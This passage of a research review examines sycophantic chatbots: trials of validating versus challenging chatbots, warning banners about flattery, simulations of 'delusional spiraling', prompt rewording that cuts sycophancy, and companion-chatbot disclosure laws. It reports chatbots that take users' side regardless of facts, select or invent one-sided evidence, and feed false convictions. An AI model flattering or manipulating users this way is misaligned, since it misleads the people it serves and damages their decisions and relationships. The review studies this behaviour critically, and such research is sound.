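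Repeated use may also change where people go for advice. Participants in every group still preferred friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker in the validated group than in the neutral one (d = 0.19). The difference appeared early and persisted. It was associated with feeling understood, finding the conversations helpful and being in a good mood, but not with feeling more certain.

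A 28-day study with OpenAI, also reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found a similar change among 981 people who talked to ChatGPT every day. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal matters rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. (Participants could choose both.) Preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people randomly assigned to discuss personal matters and did not rise among those assigned impersonal topics. People whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were also more likely to choose AI at the end, and the odds roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in validation. That association could simply reflect how much people confided, since ChatGPT can only validate feelings that people mention.

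These are all reports of preferences, but the conversations also provide some evidence of behaviour. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used the logs of the three-week trial to count how often participants asked the chatbot to make a judgement or decision for them on a personal question. Such requests made up 5.4 per cent of messages to the validating chatbot, 4.4 per cent of those to the neutral one and 5.5 per cent of those to the challenging one, so approval is not the only thing that prompts them. People may ask for more opinions when a chatbot gives definite ones, whether for or against them. The trend in these requests over the three weeks did not differ between the groups.

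The same paper describes a separate experiment that did vary the label. Each of 520 people had one conversation about an undecided personal matter, either with an openly labelled AI or with an AI presented as another participant. Requests for a judgement or decision made up 20.0 per cent of messages to the labelled AI and 11.1 per cent of messages to the supposed human. The label was not the only difference, because the researchers had also instructed the supposed human to behave like one. Still, knowing that they are talking to a machine may make people readier to hand it a decision. They might, for example, be less reluctant to ask a program than a stranger whether to leave their husband.

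### Whether validation inflates people's opinion of themselves

In short experiments, validation has also given people a higher opinion of themselves. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that brief conversations with flattering chatbots made people more likely to rate themselves above average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

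*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments on politics, involving 3,285 people in total. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. One group's chatbot validated their views on gun control, another's challenged them, and a third's had no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, used three models and separated validation from facts by having some chatbots agree or disagree without offering evidence.

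*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot in the first experiment made people's views on gun control more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and increased their certainty by 4.04. In the third experiment, the more extreme views came mainly from the one-sided facts, while people's enjoyment came mainly from the validation. This fits the evidence from Cheng and colleagues and from Conlon and Schwardmann that arguments change people's minds more than a flattering manner does.

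In the three-week trial, validated participants did not rate themselves significantly higher than the neutral group did, whether they compared themselves with the average person (d = 0.06) or with particular people in their lives (d = 0.11). The published p-values imply confidence intervals of about −0.05 to 0.17 and −0.01 to 0.23, respectively, so the results are compatible with a small boost but not a large one.

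The boost may be short-lived. Rathje and colleagues measured the effect of one brief conversation, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared surveys taken before and after three weeks. A boost that fades within hours might not show up in the later survey.

The subject of conversation may matter too. Telling people that their view on immigration is well reasoned compliments their intelligence, while telling them it is understandable that they have stopped sleeping properly is kind but also reminds them of the lapse. The control groups also differed. Rathje and colleagues' control group talked about pets, whereas the neutral group in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial got careful attention to their problems, which may have raised their self-esteem too. Asking people to rate themselves after the first and twelfth conversations in a similar trial would show whether the boost fades or whether these dilemmas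 never produce one.

### Which chatbot people choose

In study 5, 500 people each discussed a problem of their own with a validating, a neutral and a challenging chatbot in random order, exchanging three messages with each. Participants saw the chatbots only as Models A, B and C. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the validating one (interval about 50 to 59), compared with the 33.3 per cent expected by chance.

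People who chose the validating chatbot were especially likely to say that it had understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, and people who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Many people therefore seem to have picked the validating chatbot because they enjoyed talking to it, even though they didn't think its advice was better.

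Three messages are also very little to judge by. Kirk and colleagues' participants came to like the colder versions more over a month, and a similar change could reduce the validating chatbot's lead. But people in the three-week trial felt increasingly understood by the validating chatbot, and being understood was one of the main reasons people gave for choosing it.

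## Warning labels on a flattering chatbot

People did not learn to discount a chatbot's approval after three weeks of conversation with it. An on-screen notice that the chatbot tends to take their side might work faster. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in a trial published in June 2026. The team included researchers from both the three-week trial and the experiments on flattering advice.

### One chatbot, four screens

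The set-up followed the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues. Participants discussed a conflict of their own with GPT-4o, but this time everyone got the validating version. The analysis covers 2,610 people, or about 650 for each of four versions of the screen.

The first version had no banner, and the other three showed one above the chat throughout. The plain banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The validation banner also said that the chatbot was AI, and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The harm banner included all of this and warned of proven damage to people's relationships and well-being.

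Participants then rated the chatbot. The table shows how each banner changed the ratings compared with no banner, in standard deviations (d). A dash marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| | Plain banner | Validation banner | Harm banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | – | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | – | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Objectivity | – | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Quality of the replies | – | – | −0.14 |
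| Willingness to return | – | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood, validated and cared for | – | – | – |

The plain banner changed none of these ratings by as much as 0.08. The two stronger banners made people trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, but all these effects were small. In groups of this size, a d of 0.11 is barely significant, and the researchers tested six ratings for each banner, so the drop in moral trust is the most reliable result. The published p-values for the harm banner are also lower than such small effects should produce with 650 people per group, which is a reason not to rely on them heavily.

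People felt just as understood, validated and cared for under every banner. Yin and colleagues had used the same six questions and found that labelling a reply as AI rather than human lowered the score by about half a standard deviation. The two results are compatible, because people who saw no banner probably already knew they were talking to a chatbot. The plain banner could only remind people of this, and the reminder did not detectably lower the score.

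### Small benefits the trial could have missed

Participants also answered Cheng and colleagues' questions about being in the right and making amends. A banner that protected people should make them less convinced they were in the right and more willing to make amends. The table gives the estimates with their 95 per cent intervals.

| | Plain banner | Validation banner | Harm banner |
|---|---|---|---|
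| Sense of being right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Intention to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Every interval includes zero, but that alone does not show that the banners failed. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance to count a result as evidence of no meaningful benefit only if its interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more.

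For making amends, the plain and harm banners pass this test, since their intervals end at 0.14 and 0.09. The validation banner fails because its interval includes benefits of up to 0.17. For the sense of being right, both stronger banners fail, with possible benefits of up to 0.19 and 0.20. The upper end of the plain banner's interval rounds to 0.15, so it's unclear from the published figures whether it passes.

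The paper's statement that the labels "do not reduce users' susceptibility" is therefore too strong. Users' average sense of being right was lower with each of the three banners, as hoped. The two stronger banners, which share the warning about validation, had an average effect of about −0.085, with an interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.01. A trial of this size would detect a true effect of 0.08 for a single banner only about three times in ten.

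The value of such an effect depends on how much harm the flattery does. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the validating and critical versions differed by roughly 0.6 standard deviations in how far they left people feeling in the right. Measured against that gap, the stronger banners removed perhaps a seventh of the effect, and at most about a third. For making amends, the gap was only about 0.25 standard deviations, so a benefit of 0.15 would have undone more than half of it. The researchers' threshold was therefore demanding for that outcome, and the validation banner could have helped considerably without reaching it.

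The trial had no group with a non-flattering chatbot, so these comparisons use a figure from another experiment. For the same reason, the trial can't show how much the chatbot swayed people in the first place, or whether the stronger banners brought trust back down to a sensible level. The paper suggests they did when it describes them as offsetting inflated trust.

Every participant talked to a flattering chatbot, so the study also lacks a comparison with one that gave balanced advice. The same warning might have lowered trust in balanced advice by just as much, which matters to anyone considering such a banner for a real product.

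### Warnings against a chatbot that argues back

Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar result from politics. In *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, Marvel and Ju (2026) found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that a flattering chatbot causes in political discussions.

But warnings have worked when a chatbot was trying to change people's political views. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to a language model that argued against their views, or for a randomly chosen side if they were near the middle of the scale. Before the conversation, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being balanced, and that people can prompt them to persuade or to present only one side.

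In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and the warning reduced the chatbot's influence by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale (interval 0.7 to 2.9). In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5. The warning reduced the chatbot's influence by 3.2 points, though the interval just included zero.

Orchinik and Rand combined the results as percentages and estimated that warnings removed 48 per cent of the shift in people's views. When they pooled the results in points instead, warnings reduced the shift by 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift without a warning. By either estimate, the warnings did more than the banners did against flattery.

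Orchinik and Rand's warning made people harder to persuade without significantly lowering their trust in generative AI, while Ibrahim and colleagues' stronger banners lowered trust without detectably changing the chatbot's influence. This may be partly because Orchinik and Rand asked about generative AI in general, and Ibrahim and colleagues asked about the chatbot participants were using. Still, a change in trust would have been a poor guide in both studies to whether the warning protected anyone.

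The difference in influence probably arises because people already want to resist someone who disagrees with them, and a warning gives them a respectable reason to do so. Someone who has just heard that her sister was the unreasonable one has less use for such a reason. Marvel and Ju's result fits this explanation, since their chatbot also discussed politics but flattered people instead of opposing them. However, this comparison is between separate studies that used different warnings. A single experiment that gave the same warning about an agreeable and a disagreeable chatbot would be much better evidence.

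Two other experiments with chatbots that disagreed with people had similar results. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of 1,500 people, found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party cut its persuasive effect by 28 per cent. Because ChatGPT was correcting a mistake, the warning helped people keep a false belief. If people apply such warnings mainly to unwelcome messages, the warnings could leave them more open to flattery than to correction.

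### Why the warnings may have failed

Ibrahim and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that a warning changes how people evaluate the chatbot, whereas flattery works through feelings. Consistent with this, the banners did not reduce how understood and cared for people felt. Chan and Sengupta had earlier found that shoppers who saw through a store's compliments still warmed to the store.

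Other evidence counts against this explanation. Cheng and colleagues found no sign that a warmer tone made a validating reply more influential. In the three-week trial, people felt more understood by the validating chatbot than by the neutral one but were no more certain of their views. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had 407 participants read an expert recommendation about the budget for a fictional flood barrier, then talk to an assistant that argued against the experts. One version added emojis and greetings that praised the user's question. On their own, these additions made the assistant less persuasive than a plain version with the same arguments. So people may feel good about a flattering reply and be persuaded by it for largely separate reasons.

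The second explanation is that people think warnings are for somebody else. Psychologists call this the third-person effect, in which people accept that a bias is common but doubt that they have it. The banner's wording allows this, because a reader can agree that the chatbot may validate people who are wrong and still be sure that she is not one of them. The chatbot has only her account of the quarrel, which naturally supports her.

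If so, a more specific warning should work better. In their second experiment, Orchinik and Rand told some participants which opinion the model had been instructed to push on them. This warning reduced the model's influence by 3.5 points, only slightly more than the 3.2 points for the general warning. That is some evidence against the explanation, but the experiment could easily have missed a difference of three points. People may also find it easier to believe that a model has been instructed to change their opinion than that they are wrong about their own family.

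The third explanation is that labels backfire by giving people a false sense that they understand the system, which makes them rely on it more. Ibrahim and colleagues cite two studies for this, but neither supports it well. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow it over the experts. They already considered themselves knowledgeable before the experiment, and the researchers did not give them a label or a lesson. People who use AI a lot may also rely on it for other reasons.

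The second study did include a lesson. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, had 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school solve eight maths puzzles. Each puzzle came with an answer from ChatGPT that pupils could accept or reject, and half of these answers were wrong. Beforehand, 19 of the pupils spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it sensibly. The other 17 read only a brief general introduction.

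| | Read the lesson | Read the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 49% | 56% |
| Correct answers rejected | 37% | 19% |

The difference in accepting wrong answers was not significant, and with so few pupils the data are compatible with anything from a 27-point reduction to a 13-point increase. The rise in rejecting correct answers was significant. Overall, pupils who had the lesson relied on ChatGPT less than the others did, which is the opposite of what the third explanation predicts. They were also no more confident in their answers.

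The lesson seems to have made pupils more suspicious without making them much better at telling good answers from bad. Puppart and Aru doubt that a general aversion to ChatGPT explains this, because it should also have made pupils accept fewer wrong answers. But they did accept somewhat fewer, and the study was too small to show whether the drop was smaller than for correct answers. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau found a similar problem with image classification. According to TRR 318, the German research centre where they work, they gave people AI advice that grew worse during the experiment, and urging people to be sceptical tended to worsen their performance.

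Some lessons do help. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake, and *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy course improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. But puzzles and science tasks have right answers, which a suspicious pupil can try to work out for herself, while it is harder to check whether someone was right to leave a friend off the guest list.

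### What a user would need to know

Another explanation requires neither strong feelings nor self-deception. Users can know that a chatbot may flatter them without knowing when it does, so even perfectly logical users could be misled.

Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that she was right or wrong in a quarrel. An honest reply from a chatbot would be correct 80 per cent of the time either way, and a flattering one would always say she was right. If she assumes the chatbot is honest, hearing that she was right should raise her confidence from 50 to 80 per cent. Now suppose she knows that half of its replies are flattery. She would be told she was right 90 per cent of the time if she was and 60 per cent of the time if she wasn't, so her confidence should rise only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent.

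The warning removed two thirds of the effect in this invented case, but she is still right to take some encouragement from the verdict. The verdict should leave her at 50 per cent only if she knows that every reply is flattery. That was true of the chatbot in the banner trial, which was instructed to take the user's side whatever had happened, but the banner said only that it "may" flatter. Also, if users already assume that chatbots flatter about half the time, as Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest some might, such a banner gives them no new information.

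In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated long conversations between a user and a chatbot. The user says which of two claims she leans towards, the chatbot answers with a piece of evidence, and she updates her belief by the rules of probability. This repeats up to 100 times. An impartial chatbot picks its evidence at random. A flattering one picks or invents whatever best supports the opinion she has just expressed, so an early lean towards the false claim can reinforce itself. When every reply was flattery and the user didn't suspect it, half of the simulated users became at least 99 per cent sure of the false claim.

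Chandra and colleagues then gave the user full knowledge of how a flattering chatbot chooses its evidence, but left her to work out from its replies how often it was flattering her. She was misled less often, but she remained vulnerable even when the chatbot could state only true facts, because it could still choose which ones to mention.

Simulated users are not people, and the conversations in the banner trial were short. But the result about true facts probably applies to quarrels too. Cheng and colleagues found that their validating chatbot seldom brought up the other person's point of view. A banner can warn a user that she is hearing only one side, but she still has to work out the other side herself, and she may have asked the chatbot because she found that hard.

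Chandra and colleagues also point to two men who became convinced of false and outlandish ideas during long conversations with chatbots. Eugene Torres, an accountant, believed he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks thought he had made a major mathematical discovery. Transcripts show that both men came to suspect the chatbot of flattering them but carried on.

### Changing the replies instead

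If warnings do little, the alternative is a chatbot that flatters less. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest it could include other people's perspectives in its replies, or ask questions that help users think through their situation before it offers an opinion.

In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute wrote yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then rewrote each one as a statement, a belief and a conviction. For example, "Was I wrong to skip the reunion?" would become "I was right to skip the reunion", "I believe I was right" and "I am convinced I was right". They sent all the versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two other language models scored the answers for sycophancy.

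Prompts phrased as questions drew almost no sycophancy. *Ask Don't Tell*, AISI's summary of the work, reports that the versions not phrased as questions scored 24 percentage points higher on the graders' scale. The models agreed more when the user sounded more certain, and they agreed more with "I believe" than with "the user believes". GPT-4o, the model in the banner trial, was clearly more sycophantic than the two newer models.

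The researchers then had the models turn statements into questions before answering. This reduced sycophancy more than an instruction "not to be sycophantic" even when a single model did both steps, and it worked better still when a separate model did the rewriting. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found a similar pattern in six models. Telling a model not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired, whereas asking it to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero. With this method, the models still responded to real evidence.

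Telling a model "Don't be sycophantic" may fail because it names a fault without saying how to avoid it, and a banner that warns users about flattery may fail for the same reason. Rewriting a statement as a question is a specific step that a model can take. Users can take it too, and AISI recommends that they do. Puppart and Aru similarly suggested that knowledge about AI might help people mainly by changing habits, such as how they word their requests. A banner might work better if it told users to ask the chatbot whether they had been in the wrong, rather than just warning them about flattery.

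None of this yet shows that people would be better protected. Dubois and colleagues tested single replies to artificial prompts, with no human users, and the scores depended more on which model did the grading than on the topic. The case for changing the replies rests on experiments such as Cheng and colleagues' live chats, where the choice of chatbot made more difference than any of the banners. But they compared the flattering chatbot with a critical one, and a balanced one might have a smaller effect.

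Companies also have to consider whether people will use a chatbot that agrees with them less often. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes that people value truthfulness in principle, but the preferences they express can reward agreement, as they did when Ibrahim and colleagues let people compare three chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann are less worried because they found little evidence that users' choices or market forces are pushing chatbots towards more harmful flattery.

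A chatbot can be less flattering without being cold. Ibrahim and colleagues gave the validating, neutral and challenging chatbots in their three-week trial the same instructions on tone, and people who used the neutral one also felt increasingly understood.

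## Laws that make chatbots remind users they are not human

New York requires companies to show users of companion chatbots a notice similar to the plain banner in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, "This chatbot is AI, not human". The state's rule covers people who already know they are talking to a chatbot, whereas disclosure rules in California and the European Union mainly concern people who might mistake one for a person. A later New York law, S9051B, restricts what chatbots may do with minors but does not require a notice.

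| | When companies must disclose | How often they must repeat it | Special rule for minors | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | If a reasonable person would be misled | No repeats for adults | Disclosure to every known minor, then a reminder at least every three hours | In force, but the rules for minors change in 2027 |
| New York, Article 47 | At the start of a conversation, at most once a day | At least every three hours | None | In force since November 2025 |
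| New York, S9051B | No notice required | – | Ban on twelve kinds of feature | Signed, due to start in January 2027 |
| EU, Article 50 | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious | No interval set | No separate notice | In force since August 2026 |

### California's rules and their replacement

SB 243 applies to companies that offer companion chatbots to people in California. The enacted text, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, and some video-game characters and voice assistants. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not how a company advertises it, so a general assistant that people confide in may well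 count.

California's companion chatbot law requires a company to tell an adult that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. The law firm Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) notes that the law does not explain this test, and suggests that companies may want to give the notice anyway, since users who suffer an injury can sue.

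When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, whatever the user already believes. If the conversation continues, the company must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an earlier version of the bill that would have required a notice at the start and every three hours for users of all ages.

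In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which replaces the rules for minors. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025, and that OpenAI supported it. From July 2027, companies must give children a notice, in suitable language, that the chatbot is AI and repeat it "periodically" during long conversations, though the law sets no interval (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). By default, a child's sessions must end after one hour and total no more than two hours a day, so the child would never reach a three-hour reminder. Only a parent can change these settings.

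SB 1119 may also leave a gap in the three-hour reminder for known minors. It deletes the existing rules for them without setting a date, and new California laws normally take effect on 1 January, six months before the replacement reminder begins. The duty to tell people who would otherwise be misled that the chatbot is not human continues throughout.

### New York's notice for everyone

New York's Article 47 covers AI systems designed to simulate a lasting, human-like relationship. According to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, the law exempts systems that businesses use only for customer service or employee productivity, and systems used mainly for research or technical help. The maker of a general assistant could claim the second exemption, even though some people use the assistant for company.

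The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires companies to tell chatbot users, aloud or in writing, that they are not communicating with a human, even if the users already know. Companies must do this at the start of a conversation, though they need to give this opening notice only once a day, and at least every three hours while the conversation continues.

Someone who talks to a companion for twenty minutes every evening would therefore see one notice a day, and someone who talks for seven hours without stopping would see three. The section does not specify how long a pause must be to restart the three-hour period, so a company could choose whether a dinner break restarts it.

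### Disclosure in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems intended to interact directly with people, whether or not they are companions. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 50 Transparency Obligations for Providers and Deployers of Certain AI Systems*, providers must design these systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Some systems used in criminal investigations are also exempt.

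*Art. 50 AI Act*, as published on ai-act-law.eu, requires that people be told clearly, no later than their first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. It sets no interval for repeating the notice. A user who opens a well-known AI app might get no notice at all if the company can show that nobody would mistake it for a person.

The European Commission published guidelines on these duties in July 2026. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the duties began to apply. TrustArc, a compliance company, reports that the guidelines call for special consideration of children and people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. This provision could affect how a company words a notice for a ten-year-old, but it is much less specific than California's rules.

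### Bans on flattery

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on 28 October 2026. The law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), prohibits twelve kinds of chatbot feature for users under 18 and for anyone whose age the company has not checked. It covers almost any generative chatbot that gives continuing, adaptive replies, except those that can discuss only a limited subject, such as customer-service bots. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

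The prohibited features include "flattery or sycophancy". Chatbots also may not suggest that they experience human emotions, imply a personal relationship with the user, or draw on personal matters that the user mentioned more than twelve hours earlier. The law leaves the Article 47 notice in place. Its text and Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) both give 1 January 2027 as the starting date. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave 1 June.

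California's SB 1119 requires companies to take reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" when the user is a child.

Unlike a notice, these rules change the chatbot's replies, but companies will have to work out what they prohibit. New York's law does not define flattery. Telling a fifteen-year-old that her good essay is good should not count, since the praise depends on the essay. California's wording plainly allows deserved compliments, but it may not cover a chatbot that takes a child's side in every quarrel without complimenting anyone. That gap could matter, since a neutral tone did not detectably weaken the influence of validation in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. New York's ban on sycophancy probably covers this kind of side-taking.

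Both states also limit chatbots' claims to have feelings. A chatbot that tells a child "I feel your pain" would probably break New York's rule. Users who know they are talking to a machine may already partly discount such claims, as Rubin and colleagues' participants did.

### Different aims for the same notice

Lawmakers have given several reasons for disclosure. Governor Hochul's announcement of New York's AI companion law, reposted by Flack Broadcasting as *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, lists the notice under the heading "Interrupt extended use". Assemblymember Alex Bores, quoted in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, wanted the notice to interrupt the growth of emotional attachment.

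European rules focus on deception and trust. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026) says the aim is to help people recognise AI and to reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, adds that disclosure should help people avoid overreliance and judge how far to trust a system's output. California's SB 243 seems to combine two purposes, since its rule for adults applies only where someone would be misled, while its reminder for minors comes with advice to take a break.

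A notice could therefore prevent deception, limit attachment, shorten long sessions or reduce overtrust, and it could do one of these without the others. Suppose a widower talks to a companion app for four hours every night. He already knows it is a program, so a notice would not correct a false belief. It might still remind him that it is past midnight, and he might go to bed. After a year of going to bed on time, he could still be just as attached to the app and just as ready to follow its advice about his savings.

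The evidence is most discouraging on whether reminders reduce overtrust. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the plain banner had no detectable effect on how much people trusted a flattering chatbot or how much it influenced them. But participants had only one conversation and probably already knew they were talking to AI, so the trial provides little evidence about whether a notice would help someone who had been fooled, slow the growth of an attachment over several months, or end a session that had gone on too long.

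Reminders meant to prevent deception also need less evidence to justify them than reminders with the other aims. A woman who finds out that her online confidant is a program may reasonably feel wronged, even if she would have taken the same advice from a person. Telling her is justified if some people would otherwise be mistaken and would want to know. A chat app gives more clues than a single message, but people can evidently make this mistake, since many of Gallegos and colleagues' participants took an unlabelled AI message for a person's.

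A notice may weaken a user's attachment to a companion they didn't know was artificial, much as the AI label made Yin and colleagues' participants feel less connected to whoever had replied. The experiments give less reason to expect a change in someone who already knew.

Any interruption might shorten a long session, so a message about the time could work as well as one about the chatbot's nature. If California's combined notice led teenagers to go to bed earlier, that would not show that the words "not human" had contributed.

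### The argument that reminders can hurt

Reminders could do harm, according to a commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* by Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University (described in Michigan State University, 2026).

*Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, from the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, starts from studies of people who have relationships with chatbots. It reports that these people become strongly attached even though they know their companions are not human. If attachment does not depend on believing that a chatbot is human, reminding people that it isn't will not prevent them from becoming attached.

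Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that a reminder could strengthen the attachment. Some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge them, tease them or turn their colleagues against them. Confiding in any companion tends to make people feel closer to it. A reminder might therefore reassure a nervous user that it is safe to say more, which could deepen the attachment that the law was meant to limit.

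Each step is plausible, but experiments on labels give mixed support for the claim that thinking of a companion as a machine makes people open up. Raveendhran and Foulk's participants worried less about being judged by an AI, while Kleinert and colleagues' students wrote less to one, and neither experiment tested reminders.

Reminders could also cause distress. In the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, the two researchers suggest that someone who turns to a chatbot out of loneliness could feel worse when reminded that nobody is there. They expect less risk when the conversation is less emotional. Campos-Castillo also points to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a desire to join a chatbot in its reality, though this case is not evidence that a reminder causes such a desire.

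Their argument holds even if some reminders are harmless. They want researchers to find out which wording works best and how reminders affect emotional dependence. A reminder may be harmless when someone is asking for a recipe but cruel when she is describing her brother's funeral. New York's law times reminders by the clock, regardless of what the user is discussing.

The concern that reminders will distress users is hard to reconcile with the claim that users already know the chatbot is not human. If a user always has this in mind, hearing it again should not upset her much. It could upset her if she knows it but has stopped thinking about it, as someone watching a good film can forget that the characters are actors. But then the reminder does affect her, and it might also weaken her attachment to the chatbot.

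### The case for interrupting

Bores had made much the same observation in support of reminders before the commentary appeared. He accepted that people know they are talking to AI but worried that "you start to treat it like it is a human" anyway. In his view, a reminder interrupts the process by which someone develops feelings for a program.

This is close to Nass and Moon's idea of mindlessness. If people respond socially to a chatbot because they aren't thinking about what it is, a notice that makes them think about it should weaken the response. But if Reeves and Nass were right that such thinking is hard to keep up, a reminder in the third hour might make the conversation feel strange for only a few minutes.

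Supporters could also reply that distress is not always a reason to withhold a reminder. A man who feels let down by his chatbot may call his sister, which could be better for him than another comforting hour with the app, but he may also have no one to call. A mood rating taken just after the reminder would look the same in both cases, so researchers would need to know what people did next.

The risk to lonely users counts against only some kinds of notice. Someone who believes a person is typing needs to be told otherwise before they can decide whether to confide in a machine. A company could also suggest a break without mentioning that the chatbot is not human, which might shorten the session without the pain of that reminder.

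The three-hour reminder is harder to defend on these grounds, because it reaches only people who talk for a very long time. If lonely people are more likely to talk that long, the reminder will disproportionately reach the users Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about, though those users may also be the ones who most need an interruption.

### The untested three-hour interval

No published trial appears to have tested reminders every three hours, or repeated "not human" reminders at any interval in companion or emotional-support chats. Ibrahim and colleagues' banner stayed on the screen throughout a single conversation, so it did not interrupt anyone or reappear after a break. The three-week trial of validation did not test reminders. Neither New York's notification section nor the text of SB 243 explains why lawmakers chose three hours.

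Most conversations that researchers have studied lasted only minutes. Experiments that short could test the notice New York requires at the start of a conversation, but not the reminder it requires after three hours.

A useful trial would split people who already use companion apps into three groups. After three hours, one group would see nothing, another would see a suggestion to take a break, and the third would see the same suggestion with a reminder that the chatbot is not human. Comparing the last two groups would show the effect of the reminder. Researchers would have to measure session length, attachment, distress and reliance on the chatbot's advice separately, and check whether lonely people reacted differently.

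Researchers would also have to choose carefully when to assign people to groups. Suppose 2 per cent of users ever talk for three hours without stopping, and the reminder changes those users' attachment by 0.3 standard deviations. Averaged over all users, the effect would be only 0.006 standard deviations, and researchers would need about 435,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If they instead assigned users at the three-hour mark, they would need about 175 per group.

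Finding those 525 people would still mean following about 26,000 users. That would be difficult for a university laboratory, but a company with a popular companion app could do it using its ordinary records and the notices it already has to show in New York. The company would need permission to omit or change some notices, because showing one group nothing at three hours would break New York law.
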